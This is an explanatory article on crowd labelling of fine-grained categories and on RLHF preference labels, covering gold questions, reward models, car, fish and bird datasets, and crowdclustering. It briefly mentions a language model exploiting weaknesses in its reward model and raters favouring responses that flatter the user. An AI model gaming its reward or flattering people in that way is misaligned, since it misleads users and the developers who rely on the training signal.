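# Crowd labelling of fine distinctions and preference labels for outputs that raters cannot verify

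## What are crowd labels and preference labels, and when is a judgement too hard for a rater?

Crowd labelling means paying many people online to sort or mark data in small pieces, usually to train or test a machine-learning system. A crowd label is one person's answer, for instance that a photograph shows a violin. A preference label records which of two AI outputs a person judged better. Developers collect these labels in bulk to train language models, the systems behind chatbots. A rater is anyone who gives either kind of label, and a crowd worker is an untrained rater hired online for small tasks.

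Crowd labelling and preference labelling both assume that many cheap, somewhat unreliable judgements can be combined into a good one. This works well when most people can do the task. It is harder to justify when they can't, for example because nobody in the crowd knows the names of the categories, or because the outputs are long technical arguments that no rater can check. If raters don't know the categories, they can be asked only which items look alike, and their combined answers can be used to group the items. It is much less clear whether this approach also helps with AI outputs that raters can't check, and the answer depends mostly on what kind of mistakes the raters make.

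### How a crowd labelling task runs

*Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision* (Kovashka, Russakovsky and colleagues, 2016) describes how researchers built ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million labelled photographs. They ran a word, such as "violin", through image search engines to get candidate pictures. Then they paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to confirm which pictures showed a violin. The workers answered a question about each picture and didn't have to come up with the word themselves. Jobs like this typically take minutes and pay cents.

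At those prices some workers will click through without looking, so the requester needs a way to catch them. The usual tool is the gold question, which has a known answer. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (2018) describes two places to put gold questions. An entry quiz made up entirely of them keeps out people who can't do the task. Gold questions hidden among the real ones catch people who pass the quiz and then stop trying. The platform removes these people, and other workers redo their answers.

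Gold questions cost money, because someone trustworthy has to answer them first. (An answer from an expert or another trusted source is called a reference label, whatever its use.) They also become less useful over time, because a requester with a small stock has to repeat them and workers learn to spot the repeats, according to *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021). One rule of thumb in that paper sets the number of gold questions at the square root of the number of labels a worker gives, so a worker who labels 100 pictures would face about ten.

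The other standard safeguard, which is simpler and more common, is to ask several people the same question and take the majority vote. If five workers look at a picture and four say it shows a violin, the label is "violin". *Crowd Labeling* (2013) cites a 2008 result by Snow and colleagues in which the majority vote of Mechanical Turk workers was at least as good as the answers of individual experts.

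A simple majority vote assumes that all workers are equally accurate and that their answers are independent. The first assumption is fairly easy to drop, because a requester can estimate each worker's accuracy and weight the votes accordingly. Kovashka and colleagues review a lot of work that does this. The independence assumption is harder to drop. If the same photograph fools five workers, their agreement is no more evidence than one worker's answer.

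### How preference labels train a language model

A language model starts out as a system for continuing text. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives a raw model the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produces George W. Bush's name, then continues with the governor of Florida and a note about the calendar. A model with further training answers in two sentences and stops. Part of that further training uses preference labels and is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert divides the process into three steps: developers teach the model to follow instructions, collect comparisons from raters and train a second model on them, and then adjust the language model so that the second model scores its outputs highly.

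In a comparison, a rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. One response drafts a polite apology with a new deadline, and the other tells the student to "just say you were busy". It is good practice to hide where the responses came from. In a small check for *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), three non-expert raters judged 150 pairs under the neutral headings Response A and Response B, in random order, and the researchers took the majority label. That check tested a trained model, but comparisons for training can look the same. Some interfaces also ask how strongly the rater prefers one response, though Lambert notes that developers often discard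 the strength rating and keep only the choice.

Developers ask people to compare answers rather than write good ones mostly because comparing is easier. Many people who couldn't draft a tactful email can recognise one. The practice is still in use. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of a 2026 model, lists "preference selection" among the jobs that crowd workers do to improve its models.

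The second model, the one that developers fit to the comparisons, is the reward model. It takes a prompt and a response and gives a single number, r, meant to predict how well raters would like the response. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the final layer, which would normally predict the next word, with one that outputs a score. To connect scores with choices they use a formula that goes back to a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

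P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose the polite email scores 2 and the curt one scores 1. The difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73. So the reward model predicts that a rater will choose the polite email 73% of the time. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, since only the difference enters the formula. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, conclude that comparisons can determine only the differences between scores, not the scores themselves. A high score doesn't mean a response is good in any absolute sense.

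Training adjusts the reward model so that it assigns high probability to the choices raters made. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the rater's choice. If the rater picked the polite email, the penalty is about 0.31. If she picked the curt one, it is about 1.31, and the adjustment pulls the two scores closer together or reverses them. After many thousands of labels, the scores reflect what the raters tended to choose.

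Zeng and colleagues spell out the model of the rater behind the Bradley-Terry formula. Each response has a true score. The rater perceives that score plus some random noise, separate for each response, and picks the response that seems higher. If the noise follows a particular statistical distribution, the formula follows exactly. Researchers first used models of this family to describe how people tell apart similar weights or tones. Occasional random slips are a reasonable description of the errors people make in those tasks, but less obviously of the errors they make when comparing two legal opinions.

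In the last step, the language model generates responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher-scoring responses. Nobody needs to read these responses. Liu and colleagues explain that developers add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because the language model can otherwise exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving. But human judgement enters this step mainly through the labels, so if raters consistently preferred something bad, training would produce more of it.

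### What makes a judgement hard

Sometimes a rater can see a difference but has no name for it. For example, a blue jay has a pale face, and a Steller's jay has a dark head and crest. Someone who has never heard of either bird can sort ten photographs of them into two piles in a minute, but can only guess when asked "Is this a Steller's jay?" because she doesn't know which bird the name refers to.

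Two trim levels of the same car can be hard to tell apart by eye. They may share every body panel and differ only in the wheels and a badge on the boot lid, and a rater who doesn't know where to look will think she has seen the same car twice. Kovashka and colleagues mention that telling violins from violas may also take detailed domain knowledge. For categories like these, requesters add a training and testing stage before the real work. Gold questions also become less reliable, since a conscientious worker may get them wrong as often as a lazy one. Researchers then have to look for questions that are hard enough to blend in but easy enough that a wrong answer still indicates carelessness.

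Both cases involve a fine distinction, meaning a difference between categories that an untrained rater cannot name and may not notice. Grouping methods grew out of problems like these, including a car-labelling project. They replace "What is this?" with a same/different question, which shows two items and asks whether they belong to the same category. The jay-sorter can answer that question. For the car trims, the hope is that if enough people compare enough pairs, they will collectively notice the badge. Either way, the result is a set of unnamed groups, which an expert or another source of reference labels can name afterwards.

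An output is unverifiable when the available raters can't establish whether it is correct, or how good it is, with the time, knowledge and tools they have. For example, a rater comparing two four-page proofs of the same theorem, one of which has a gap on page three, can see that they differ and may even be able to say where. But if she doesn't know the mathematics, she can't tell which one is right, and looking longer won't help much. Two answers about whether it is safe to combine two medicines pose the same difficulty, even though they are only a few lines of ordinary English. Whether an output is unverifiable depends on who is rating it, since a pharmacist might settle the medicines question in seconds.

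Hiring an expert rater, such as a pharmacist, is possible but expensive. *JudgmentBench* (2026), a comparison of ways to assess legal work, recruited 51 lawyers, who produced about 3,070 scores and comparisons across 30 tasks. It valued their 242 recorded hours at $48,500, or about $16 a judgement. Lambert puts the cost of an ordinary human preference label in 2026 at a dollar or more, and sometimes above ten dollars per prompt.

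It is also hard to simplify the task enough for a crowd worker to do it. *WebGPT* (2021) used mostly university-educated contractors to compare answers from a language model that searched the web. The researchers saw no straightforward way to split these comparisons into much simpler ones. To check quality, they completed about 100 comparisons themselves, gave the same ones to every contractor, and tracked how often people agreed. These comparisons resemble gold questions, except that the "known answer" is the researchers' own opinion.

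Grouping alone doesn't produce preference labels for the proofs or the medicines. A crowd might sort twenty medical answers into those that say the combination is safe and those that say it isn't, but the sorting doesn't show which group is better, and a preference label needs that ranking. The birds were easier because only the names were missing once they were sorted. It is still an open question whether there is some way to recover the ranking for the medical answers.

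### Facts out of reach and matters of taste

Some hard comparisons have no right answer. Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and asks readers which poem is better. He contrasts this with the question of who is president of the United States, which has a right answer. If raters disagree about the poems, none of them is wrong, and a majority vote shows which poem most of them liked. Disagreement about the medicines, by contrast, means that some raters are wrong, possibly the majority.

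Preference labels mix the two. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers Jacob Zuma. The other answers Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that its information may be out of date, and wins the comparison. A rater who follows the news could choose the second answer because it was right, and one who doesn't could give the same label because the answer was longer and sounded careful. Lambert makes the related point that the chosen response is often just the better of the two on offer, and both can be wrong.

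Questions of value raise a different problem, because the rater may not have a view to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of behavioural research in which people answered questions on which they had no opinion, or formed one on the spot from cues in the wording. If this happens in preference labelling, the label is unreliable even though there was no fact to get wrong.

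### Random and systematic error

When a question has a correct answer, the value of combining raters' answers depends on whether their errors are random or systematic. A random error varies independently from rater to rater or from question to question, as when someone misclicks or gets tired and guesses. Another rater is as likely to err in the other direction, so these errors tend to cancel when the answers are combined. A systematic error goes in a direction that raters share. If most people take a confident tone as a sign of expertise, a confident wrong answer beats a hesitant right one, and asking more people only makes the wrong result look more reliable.

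A rater's bias matters mainly when other raters share it. One worker with a habit of picking the option on the left does little harm in a large crowd if the others don't have the same habit. Lambert lists several biases that raters do seem to share: they favour longer responses, certain formatting, responses that open well, and responses that flatter the user or agree with what the user already believes.

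The same textbook has a rule of thumb that human preference data is "high-noise and low-bias", where "low" is relative to labels from AI systems, which Lambert calls low-noise and high-bias. Averaging removes noise but not bias. Ghafouri and colleagues looked at two RLHF datasets and found that raters' inconsistency was systematic and leaned in one direction. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Close votes alone would probably cause some flips, but the shift in the average is stronger evidence of bias, because it means that the inconsistent raters were answering differently from the rest, as well as more erratically.

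When raters label pictures of violins, a requester can discover a mistake they share, because somebody knows which pictures show violins and can write gold questions about them. For outputs that raters cannot verify, this check is missing unless someone pays an expert to provide it. Agreement between raters is a poor substitute, because raters who share a mistake also agree with each other. In experiments, answers that raters could not check have misled them in this way.

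## How can untrained raters label categories they cannot name?

In *Scalable Annotation of Fine-Grained Categories Without Experts* (2017), Gebru, Krause and colleagues used same/different questions and the help of about a thousand Mechanical Turk workers to build a collection of 712,430 car photographs in 2,657 classes. Most drivers would be unable to tell some of these classes apart. For example, the 2011 GMC Sierra 1500 pickup comes as an SLE and as a work truck, and the visible difference is a small opening in the work truck's metal bumper.

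### Sorting 15,213 kinds of car

You can't tell from manufacturers' names which cars look alike. A 2011 Ford F-150 Supercrew HD looks the same as the LL version and very different from the SVT. No program can learn to separate the HD from the LL by sight, so the two belong in one class. The crowd's job was to work out which names to merge.

The researchers began with a list of 15,213 types of car from edmunds.com, with example photographs of each. Comparing every pair would take about 116 million questions. To avoid most of these, they arranged the list as a tree, branching by make, then model, then body type, and then year and trim (the version of the car, such as Honda's LX). They assumed that cars of different makes never look the same, so no worker had to compare a Honda with a BMW. Workers first compared the trims of one model and body type within a single year. Then they compared trims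 with the same name across years to find out when a car's appearance had changed.

Each question showed photographs of two types and asked, "Are these two cars the same?" Workers answered six questions at a time, two of which were gold questions. The researchers linked the two types whenever the answer was "yes". If A looks the same as B, and B looks the same as C, then A should look the same as C, so every pair in a set of lookalikes should be linked, forming a clique. Where the links among some types didn't form a clique, the researchers asked about those types again. Finally, they made each connected component a class, so types joined by any chain of links ended up in the same class.

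The workers also had to know which differences to ignore. Two photographs of one car can differ in colour, lighting and angle, or in whether the boot is open. Gebru and colleagues point out that whoever creates the dataset must decide in advance what counts as a difference and explain this to the workers. The crowd therefore had some help in discovering the categories.

Sellers on craigslist.com and cars.com, not the crowd, identified the car in each photograph, since their adverts usually give the make, model, year and trim. The researchers searched for each of the 15,213 types and downloaded photographs from adverts whose titles contained all the right words. Workers then removed pictures with no car in them. If an advert was titled "2011 Ford F-150 Supercrew LL" and the crowd had merged the LL with the HD, the photograph went into the merged class. The method therefore suits things like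 shoes and phones, which have complete product lists and plenty of online sellers who know what they are selling, but it would be much harder to use for cells under a microscope.

The whole project cost about $6,000. The researchers estimated that hiring experts would have cost about $119,000, assuming an expert was paid $10 an hour and spent a minute on each photograph. Collecting and filtering the photographs took $5,000 of the $6,000, leaving about $1,000 for the grouping. Hiring an expert only to draw up the class list, and using the sellers' labels for the photographs, would also have cost far less than $119,000, so most of the saving seems to come from the sellers' free labels.

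### How accurate the car classes were

To test the classes, the researchers hired an expert to sort all 92 types of Honda Accord sedan on the list into sets that look the same. For each type c, they compared the set of cars that the expert had grouped with c (S_exp) with the set that the crowd method had grouped with it (S_alg):

overlap for c = |S_exp ∩ S_alg| / |S_exp ∪ S_alg|

The numerator counts the cars in both sets, and the denominator counts the cars in at least one. Suppose the expert groups a given Accord with four others, and the crowd groups it with the same four and a fifth. The overlap is 4/5, or 80%. The average overlap across the 92 types was 81.09%.

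Gebru and colleagues describe this as comparable to an expert. The result is decent, but it covers only one car model, the Accord, and one expert, so there is no way to know how well two experts would have agreed.

They also checked 100 random photographs from each of 170 classes, 17,000 in all, and found that 96.6% showed a car of the right class. This mainly tests the adverts. If the crowd had wrongly merged two trims, a photograph of either would probably still pass, because the crowd's class would include both.

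Wrong merges were the main concern. According to the researchers, workers were usually right when they reported a difference, but they could miss subtle differences and answer "same".

### What one wrong link does

Connected components are very sensitive to this kind of mistake. Suppose there are two groups of five car types, where the types within a group look identical and the two groups differ by a badge. Workers compare all 25 pairs that have one type from each group, and they wrongly answer "same" 2% of the time, independently for each pair. The chance of at least one wrong link is 1 − 0.98^25, or about 40%, and one wrong link is enough to merge the two groups into a single class of ten. If the groups had ten types each, there would be 100 such pairs, and the chance of at least one wrong link would be about 87%.

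A wrong "different" does much less harm. A group of five types has ten internal pairs, and as few as four links can hold it together. Workers would have to miss all four of a type's links to cut it off from the rest. But the car workers seldom made this mistake. Their most common error was a wrong "same", which the method tolerates poorly.

The clique check can detect this kind of merge. A true group of ten should have 45 links, but the fused group has only 21, made up of ten from each original group plus the wrong one. Because 24 links are missing, the researchers ask the raters again. If the new answers replace the old ones, a wrong link will turn up again in 40% of cases, which leaves about a 16% chance of failing both times. It would be safer to keep only the links that get a "yes" in both rounds. That cuts the chance of a wrong merge to about 1%. It also removes a few true links, but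 the groups usually have enough without them.

These figures depend on the errors being independent. If the badge is so small that nobody notices it, all 25 answers are "same". The ten types then have all 45 links and form a perfect clique, so the check detects no error. This is a persistent error, meaning that asking again gives the same wrong answer, because workers miss the badge every time.

The check also cannot detect a wrong link when a model has only two trims in a given year, because two linked types always form a clique. And it is weak across years, because workers compared only trims with the same name and so never saw most of the pairs that could have revealed a wrong link.

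Gebru and colleagues suggest asking workers to draw a box around the part of the car that differs, which would give more information than a yes-or-no answer. Another option is to reduce the influence of single links by using statistical models that combine many partial groupings. How well these methods work depends on the pattern of raters' errors, which theoretical work on noisy same/different answers also addresses.

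### Matching fish to textbook pictures

The car project had a name for every item and needed to sort the items into groups. Often, raters must instead name what a picture shows when they don't know any of the names. *Do you need experts in the crowd?* (He, van Ossenbruggen and de Vries, 2013) covers one such case, identifying the fish species in footage from underwater cameras on Taiwanese coral reefs. Few people can do this, and even marine biologists who specialise in Australian reefs do worse on Taiwanese fish than local specialists.

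Three biologists with 10 to 30 years' experience of these reefs labelled 190 pictures and often disagreed. Some species are impossible to tell apart in the footage. For instance, biologists normally distinguish *Chromis chrysura* from *Chromis margaritifer* by body size, but a fish's size on screen depends on its distance from the camera.

The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

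kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people agree on 70% of pictures and would agree on 10% by chance, kappa is 0.60/0.90, or 0.67. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For species, the three pairs of biologists scored 0.48, 0.55 and 0.67.

For everyone else, the researchers turned the task into a game. A player saw one picture from the footage next to textbook pictures of up to seven species, and clicked the one that looked like the same fish, or "others" if none did. Each click earned one point for every biologist who had given that label. The players, who included schoolchildren, were volunteers from the researchers' social network and from public events. In the first experiment, 22 people played and each picture received about 19 answers. The researchers took the most common answer for each picture.

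| Who is compared | Kappa, species | Kappa, family |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with each other | 0.48–0.67 | 0.75–0.85 |
| Players with biologists, right answer always shown | 0.55–0.65 | 0.72–0.83 |
| New players with biologists, right answer missing for 25% of questions | 0.45–0.65 | 0.68–0.73 |

When the right answer was always on the screen, the crowd agreed with the biologists about as well as the biologists agreed with each other. This is impressive for people who had never heard of most of these fish, though the biologists disagreed enough to make it a low standard. The players also had a lot of help, because the researchers had used the biologists' own labels to narrow hundreds of species to seven candidates, mostly by picking species that a biologist had named for similar-looking pictures.

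Without expert labels, software would have to pick the candidates and would sometimes leave out the right one. To simulate this, He and colleagues removed the right answer from 25% of the questions in a second experiment. New players scored 0.72, compared with 0.84 in the first experiment, on a scale where 1 means the crowd's favourite always matched the biologists'. They were more likely to get confused when the right fish was missing and a lookalike was on the screen. Four people who had also played the first version did as well as before, but they contributed only nine sessions. Because many of the new players had stopped after one session, the researchers compared first sessions alone and still found a drop.

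With practice, players' running average rose from 0.42 of the available points on the first picture of a species to 0.70 by the 25th, so they were learning to recognise the species as well as individual pictures. But the points came from the biologists' votes, which wouldn't be available in real use. He and colleagues mention agreement with other players as a possible substitute but didn't test it. It seems risky, because players who earn points for agreeing may learn each other's mistakes, which would turn random errors into systematic ones.

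### Easier questions and better-informed raters

A requester can ask raters about attributes rather than categories, such as whether a bird has a striped breast, and then look up the combination in a field guide. Untrained raters can answer many such questions, but they don't always mean the same thing by the words. Kovashka and colleagues describe two workers who labelled similar rubber boots. One called a boot with a flower print ornate, while the other said a camouflage boot wasn't ornate because the word means having extra items added.

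Comparisons make some of these judgements easier. It may be unclear whether a person with a faint smile counts as smiling, but most people can say which of two faces is smiling more. Even then, raters disagree about some attributes.

Requesters can also use the crowd to find out where two categories differ, which might help with the badge. In a game called Bubbles, which Kovashka and colleagues also describe, a worker sees a blurred picture and uncovers a few small circles to decide which of two categories it belongs to. The circles show which parts of the picture help to tell the categories apart.

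Researchers can also ask raters for less detailed labels, since most people can tell a duck from an owl. *Non-expert Labels Improve Fine-Grained Object Recognition* (Marino, 2016) tested how much such coarse labels help a program learn to recognise 555 kinds of bird. With 4,995 photographs labelled in full detail, the program got 41.8% right. Adding 47,706 photographs labelled with 130 broader groups raised this to 47.9%, while full labels on all the photographs raised it to 69.1%. In a similar experiment with dogs, a program did better with ten detailed labels per breed than with five detailed labels and 95 coarse ones.

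The gain is real but modest, and it is probably overstated because no untrained person labelled anything in these experiments. Marino made existing labels coarser, so the "non-expert" labels had none of the mistakes that real non-experts would add. Someone also had to build groups that a beginner could recognise, and biological classification is only a rough guide to which birds look alike. A female mallard, for example, looks more like an American black duck than like a male mallard.

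Another approach is to find people who already know the subject and would enjoy the work. Van Horn, Branson and colleagues (2015), in *Building a bird recognition app and large scale dataset with citizen scientists*, recruited birdwatchers through Facebook and gave them the same quizzes as Mechanical Turk workers, with 37 possible sparrows or 32 possible shorebirds and a gallery of pictures for each. A single birdwatcher was more accurate than ten workers combined. On the sparrow quiz, the majority vote of ten workers was wrong more than 30% of the time. The birdwatchers were unpaid and also faster, taking about 8 seconds a picture while the workers took 19. When the task was only to click on the bird's beak, tail and other parts, the two groups were equally good.

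Untrained raters seem to have done much worse on the sparrow quiz than in the fish game, though the quiz had 37 options where the game had at most seven, and the fish players saw points as they played. The fish researchers also measured agreement with biologists who disagreed among themselves, so a crowd could match them and still make many mistakes. Van Horn and colleagues conclude that simply combining workers' answers doesn't lead to the right label, as one would expect if most people make the same mistakes about the same sparrows. They acknowledge that a cleverer method of combining the answers would probably help, but doubt that it could close the gap.

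They also found that crowd checking could be worse than no checking. Searches for 40 bird species on the photo site Flickr returned the right bird 81% of the time, presumably because the photographers knew what they had photographed. A program trained on all these pictures got 78% right, the same as one trained on an expert's selection. When the researchers kept only the pictures that received votes from five workers, accuracy fell to 68%, largely because this removed four-fifths of the pictures. As with the cars, the useful knowledge came from the people who had uploaded the photographs. Some wrong labels in the training data did little harm, but the test data needed to be labelled correctly.

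### Have vision-language models taken over?

A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts images. Researchers now use these models for many jobs that once went to crowd workers, partly because they cost less. *FineGen* (2026), a system that uses them to write and check detailed image descriptions, reports a cost of less than a cent per image. It estimates that an expert would charge between 50 cents and a dollar.

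Models have only partly taken over the labelling of fine distinctions. In *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that the open model InternVL3 was almost perfect at telling birds from insects, but chose the right genus 91% of the time and the right species within a genus only 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also got worse as the categories got closer. Developers have released stronger models since, so today's figures are probably higher. Results also vary a lot by subject matter. Another model, Qwen2.5-VL, picked the right type of aircraft from a short list 95% of the time.

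Some models have the same trouble as a person who can sort jays into two piles but doesn't know which pile is the Steller's jays. Yu and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL on aircraft photographed from above. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal representation of the images identified 96% of the aircraft, but the model itself chose the right name from a list only 71% of the time. *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt, 2026) reports a similar gap in most of the 15 smaller models tested. Molmo, for example, scored 68.4%, while its image-processing component alone scored 86.7%. In these cases, the model already contains much of the information needed to tell the categories apart, but has more difficulty matching them to their names.

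Researchers have responded by asking models questions much like the ones for crowds. *Same or Not?* (2025) uses prompts such as "Do these two images show a bird of the same species?" In *FieldGuideRAG* (Ding, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a model plays something close to the fish game, comparing a picture with a reference photograph of each candidate species. The photographs improved its judgements more than the species' names did, and written descriptions added little. The model's match scores could also flag pictures whose species was missing from the collection, the situation that had confused new players of the fish game.

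Other models handle missing answers badly. In *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a collection of pictures of data-centre hardware, a model's labels matched those of human annotators on 66% of images, but on only 22% of the images that the annotators had marked "none". Programs trained on the model's labels had the same weakness. Testing them on the model's labels also overstated their performance, giving an average score of 71.0% against 64.4% on human labels. *Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?* (2026) reports that models small enough to run on portable devices, when asked to name a species without a list, sometimes confidently gave names of species that don't exist.

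Local knowledge matters for models too, as it did for the reef biologists. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) describes a specialised model for UK wildlife cameras that labelled 88.8% of 20,212 test images correctly, compared with 59.0% for SpeciesNet, a general wildlife model. An earlier version of the specialised model, without the British training, gave the labels "raccoon" and "chamois", though neither animal lives wild in Britain.

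People and models often share the work. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), Kisel, Volkov and colleagues had human annotators relabel 31,250 ImageNet photographs, with a list of models' suggestions in view. They later showed annotators difficult images on which GPT-4o and the new labels disagreed, along with both answers but not their sources. In about half of these cases, the annotators adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to their own. The researchers still left out most of the closely related wild animals, because labelling them takes expert knowledge.

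Model labels may be good enough for training even when they are clearly worse than human labels. In *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Good Annotators for Image Tagging?*, Xie, Xiao and colleagues (2026) put the quality of model-made tags at about 50% to 80% of the human level. Programs trained on those tags still reached over 90% of the performance of programs trained on human tags. This fits what the bird researchers found about wrong labels in training data.

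Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Corrected Labels Learning*, save more human time by asking people to correct labels only for images on which models disagree. This is an efficient way to find mistakes that only some of the models make, but if they all make the same mistake, nobody checks the image. That could easily happen with fine distinctions, where a small cue can sway a model. When Yu and colleagues added a false hint to the question, such as that the bird "seems to be a black-footed albatross", Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on yes/no questions about birds fell from 71% to 29%. A misleading caption could push several models towards the same wrong label, which would then stay in the dataset because the models agreed.

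## How is one grouping rebuilt from many small and conflicting ones?

Gebru and colleagues could tell workers which cars to compare because they started from a list of every type, arranged by make and model. Someone with 10,000 unlabelled photographs has no such list, and one person is unlikely to look through them all and decide how to group them. In *Crowdclustering* (2011), Gomes, Welinder and colleagues asked whether a crowd could come up with the categories itself when each worker sees only a small part of the collection.

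### Sorting small sets that overlap

In their system, a worker sees a screen of M images and groups them by marking those that belong together with the same colour. She can make as many groups as she likes, and can give an image unlike all the others its own group. The instructions may point her towards certain features, but she gets no category names, definitions or examples.

The colours mean nothing outside that screen. One worker may use red for kitchens and another for beaches, and the same worker may group images differently on her next screen. So the researchers record only whether each pair of images on a screen shares a colour. One sorting of M images therefore answers M(M − 1)/2 same/different questions, or 630 for 36 images.

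Two screens with no images in common can't be connected, so the researchers put each image on several screens, V on average, in different random company. R workers sort each screen. For a collection of N images,

number of sortings = R × ⌈NV/M⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. Take 1,000 images, 36 to a screen, with each image on six screens and five workers per screen. Then NV/M is 6,000/36, which rounds up to 167 screens. Five workers each make 835 sortings, and 835 × 630 is 526,050 answers. There are only 499,500 pairs among 1,000 images, so this sounds like plenty. But five workers answer each question, so the answers cover at most 167 × 630 = 105,210 different pairs, or about 21% of the total.

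Gomes and colleagues have to infer the rest from chains of matches, as the car project did. They treat a chain as evidence, which other answers can outweigh, whereas in the car project a single link was enough to join two groups.

### A model of raters who disagree

Their method, Bayesian crowdclustering, represents each image as a point in space and each worker as a way of comparing points. Nobody supplies the positions. An algorithm works them out from the answers, so that images which workers often put together end up close to each other. The probability that worker j gives the answer "same" for images a and b is

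P(same) = 1/(1 + exp(−A)), where A = x_a′W_j x_b + τ_j

Here x_a and x_b are the coordinates of the two images, with four numbers each in the experiments. W_j is a table of weights for how much each direction in the space matters to this worker, and τ_j (tau) is her general tendency to answer "same". The curve that turns A into a probability is the one in the Bradley-Terry formula.

Gomes and colleagues give the example of one worker who sorts objects into tall and short, and another who sorts the same objects into red and blue. Suppose an object's first coordinate is 1 for tall and −1 for short, and its second is 1 for red and −1 for blue. The height-sorter has a weight of 3 on height, no weight on colour, and a tau of 0. For a tall red object and a tall blue one, A is 3 and she answers "same" with probability 0.95. For a tall red object and a short red one, A is −3 and the probability is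 0.05. The colour-sorter has her weight on colour instead, so she tends to give the opposite answer for both pairs.

A vote between these two workers would be a tie, although neither has made a mistake. The model can use both workers' answers, which together separate four sets: tall red, short red, tall blue and short blue. These are atomic groups, the pieces from which each worker builds her own categories. The height-sorter joins them into tall and short, and the colour-sorter joins them into red and blue.

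The weights also help distinguish a coarse worker from a careless one. If all of a worker's weights and her tau are 0, the formula gives 0.5 for every pair, as it would for someone clicking at random. A coarse worker gives firm answers but treats several atomic groups as one. In an experiment with 1,000 photographs of scenes, one worker who did 74 sortings separated bedrooms from other rooms. Another, who did 15, put all the indoor scenes together and combined city streets with highways. A third did a single sorting that matched none of the atomic groups, and its labels seemed largely random when the researchers looked at them.

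This is useful because it needs no gold questions, but it depends on other workers' answers. An expert who sorted by something nobody else had noticed might look much like a careless worker, especially after only one sorting.

The algorithm estimates the images' positions, the workers' weights and the number of groups together. It starts with a rough guess and improves one set of unknowns at a time while holding the others fixed. The method is Bayesian, so it starts with assumptions about likely values, such as weights near 0, and moves away from them only when the data support doing so. The procedure always settles on an answer, but a better one may exist.

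### How close the groups came to an expert's

To score the results, the researchers used variation of information (VI), which measures how much two groupings of the same items differ:

VI = H(expert's group | crowd's group) + H(crowd's group | expert's group)

Each H is the average uncertainty that remains about an image's place in one grouping when you know its place in the other. Identical groupings have a VI of 0. Suppose there are ten bird species with equal numbers of photographs, and the crowd's only mistake is to merge them into five pairs. Knowing the species tells you the crowd's group, so one H is 0. Knowing the crowd's group leaves two equally likely species, so the other H is one bit. The VI is therefore 1 bit, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms.

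Workers sorted 1,354 photographs of ten bird species and 3,845 photographs of stoneflies, a kind of insect. The researchers told them to sort by species. The researchers then compared their own model with two existing methods for combining groupings, one by Strehl and Ghosh and one based on matrix factorisation, and with a version of the model that treated all the workers as one person.

| Method | VI, birds | VI, stoneflies |
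|---|---|---|
| Bayesian crowdclustering | 1.103 | 2.448 |
| Same model, all workers treated as one | 1.721 | 2.735 |
| Strehl and Ghosh | 1.256 | 3.836 |
| Matrix factorisation | 1.500 | 4.571 |

Bayesian crowdclustering did best on both, even though the researchers gave the two existing methods the correct number of categories and their own method had to infer it. Modelling workers separately clearly helped, particularly with the birds.

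In absolute terms the results are less impressive. The bird score is slightly worse than that of the imaginary crowd that merged ten species into five pairs, and the stonefly score is much worse. The scores can't support the paper's suggestion that the method may be better than a single expert's annotations, because a single expert supplied the reference labels and any departure from them counts as an error.

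The groups drew on the whole crowd, even though the busiest fifth of workers in the scenes experiment did nearly 80% of the sortings. When the same number of sortings remained, removing the many occasional workers damaged the groups more than removing the busiest few.

### What else is on the screen

An expert had divided the scenes into 13 categories. The crowd's sortings gave 11 groups, and the largest combined kitchens, living rooms and offices.

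Gomes and colleagues suspected that workers had seen the few indoor pictures as one category because most of the 36 pictures on a screen showed beaches, forests and streets. So the researchers repeated the exercise using only the images from the big indoor group. This time workers separated the kitchens, living rooms and offices, and the algorithm recovered all three categories.

More workers would probably not have fixed the first result, since they would have seen the same sort of screen and lumped the rooms together too. This systematic error went away only when the researchers changed the question. The same kind of error probably explains why, with 37,794 pictures of accessories, the crowd easily found the four main categories (bags, earrings, ties and women's shoes) but none of the 27 finer ones, such as backpacks and totes.

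Zooming in on a group doesn't always help. When the researchers showed workers only the images from a group made up mostly of mountains, the workers couldn't subdivide them consistently, and the algorithm returned a single group. Workers split another group, which included highways, into three by the number of cars on the road, an easily visible difference that wasn't in the expert's list. A requester who keeps zooming in may get finer categories without getting the ones she wanted.

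### Two items or three?

Labelling a screen of 36 images is a lot of work, and a worker can instead compare just two. Korlakai Vinayak and Hassibi (2016), in *Crowdsourced Clustering*, found that showing three images at a time is better than showing two for the same budget.

Speed is part of the reason. A question about three items gives three pair answers, but workers took only about one and a half times as long on it as on a question about two items, so the same paid time yields roughly twice as many pair answers.

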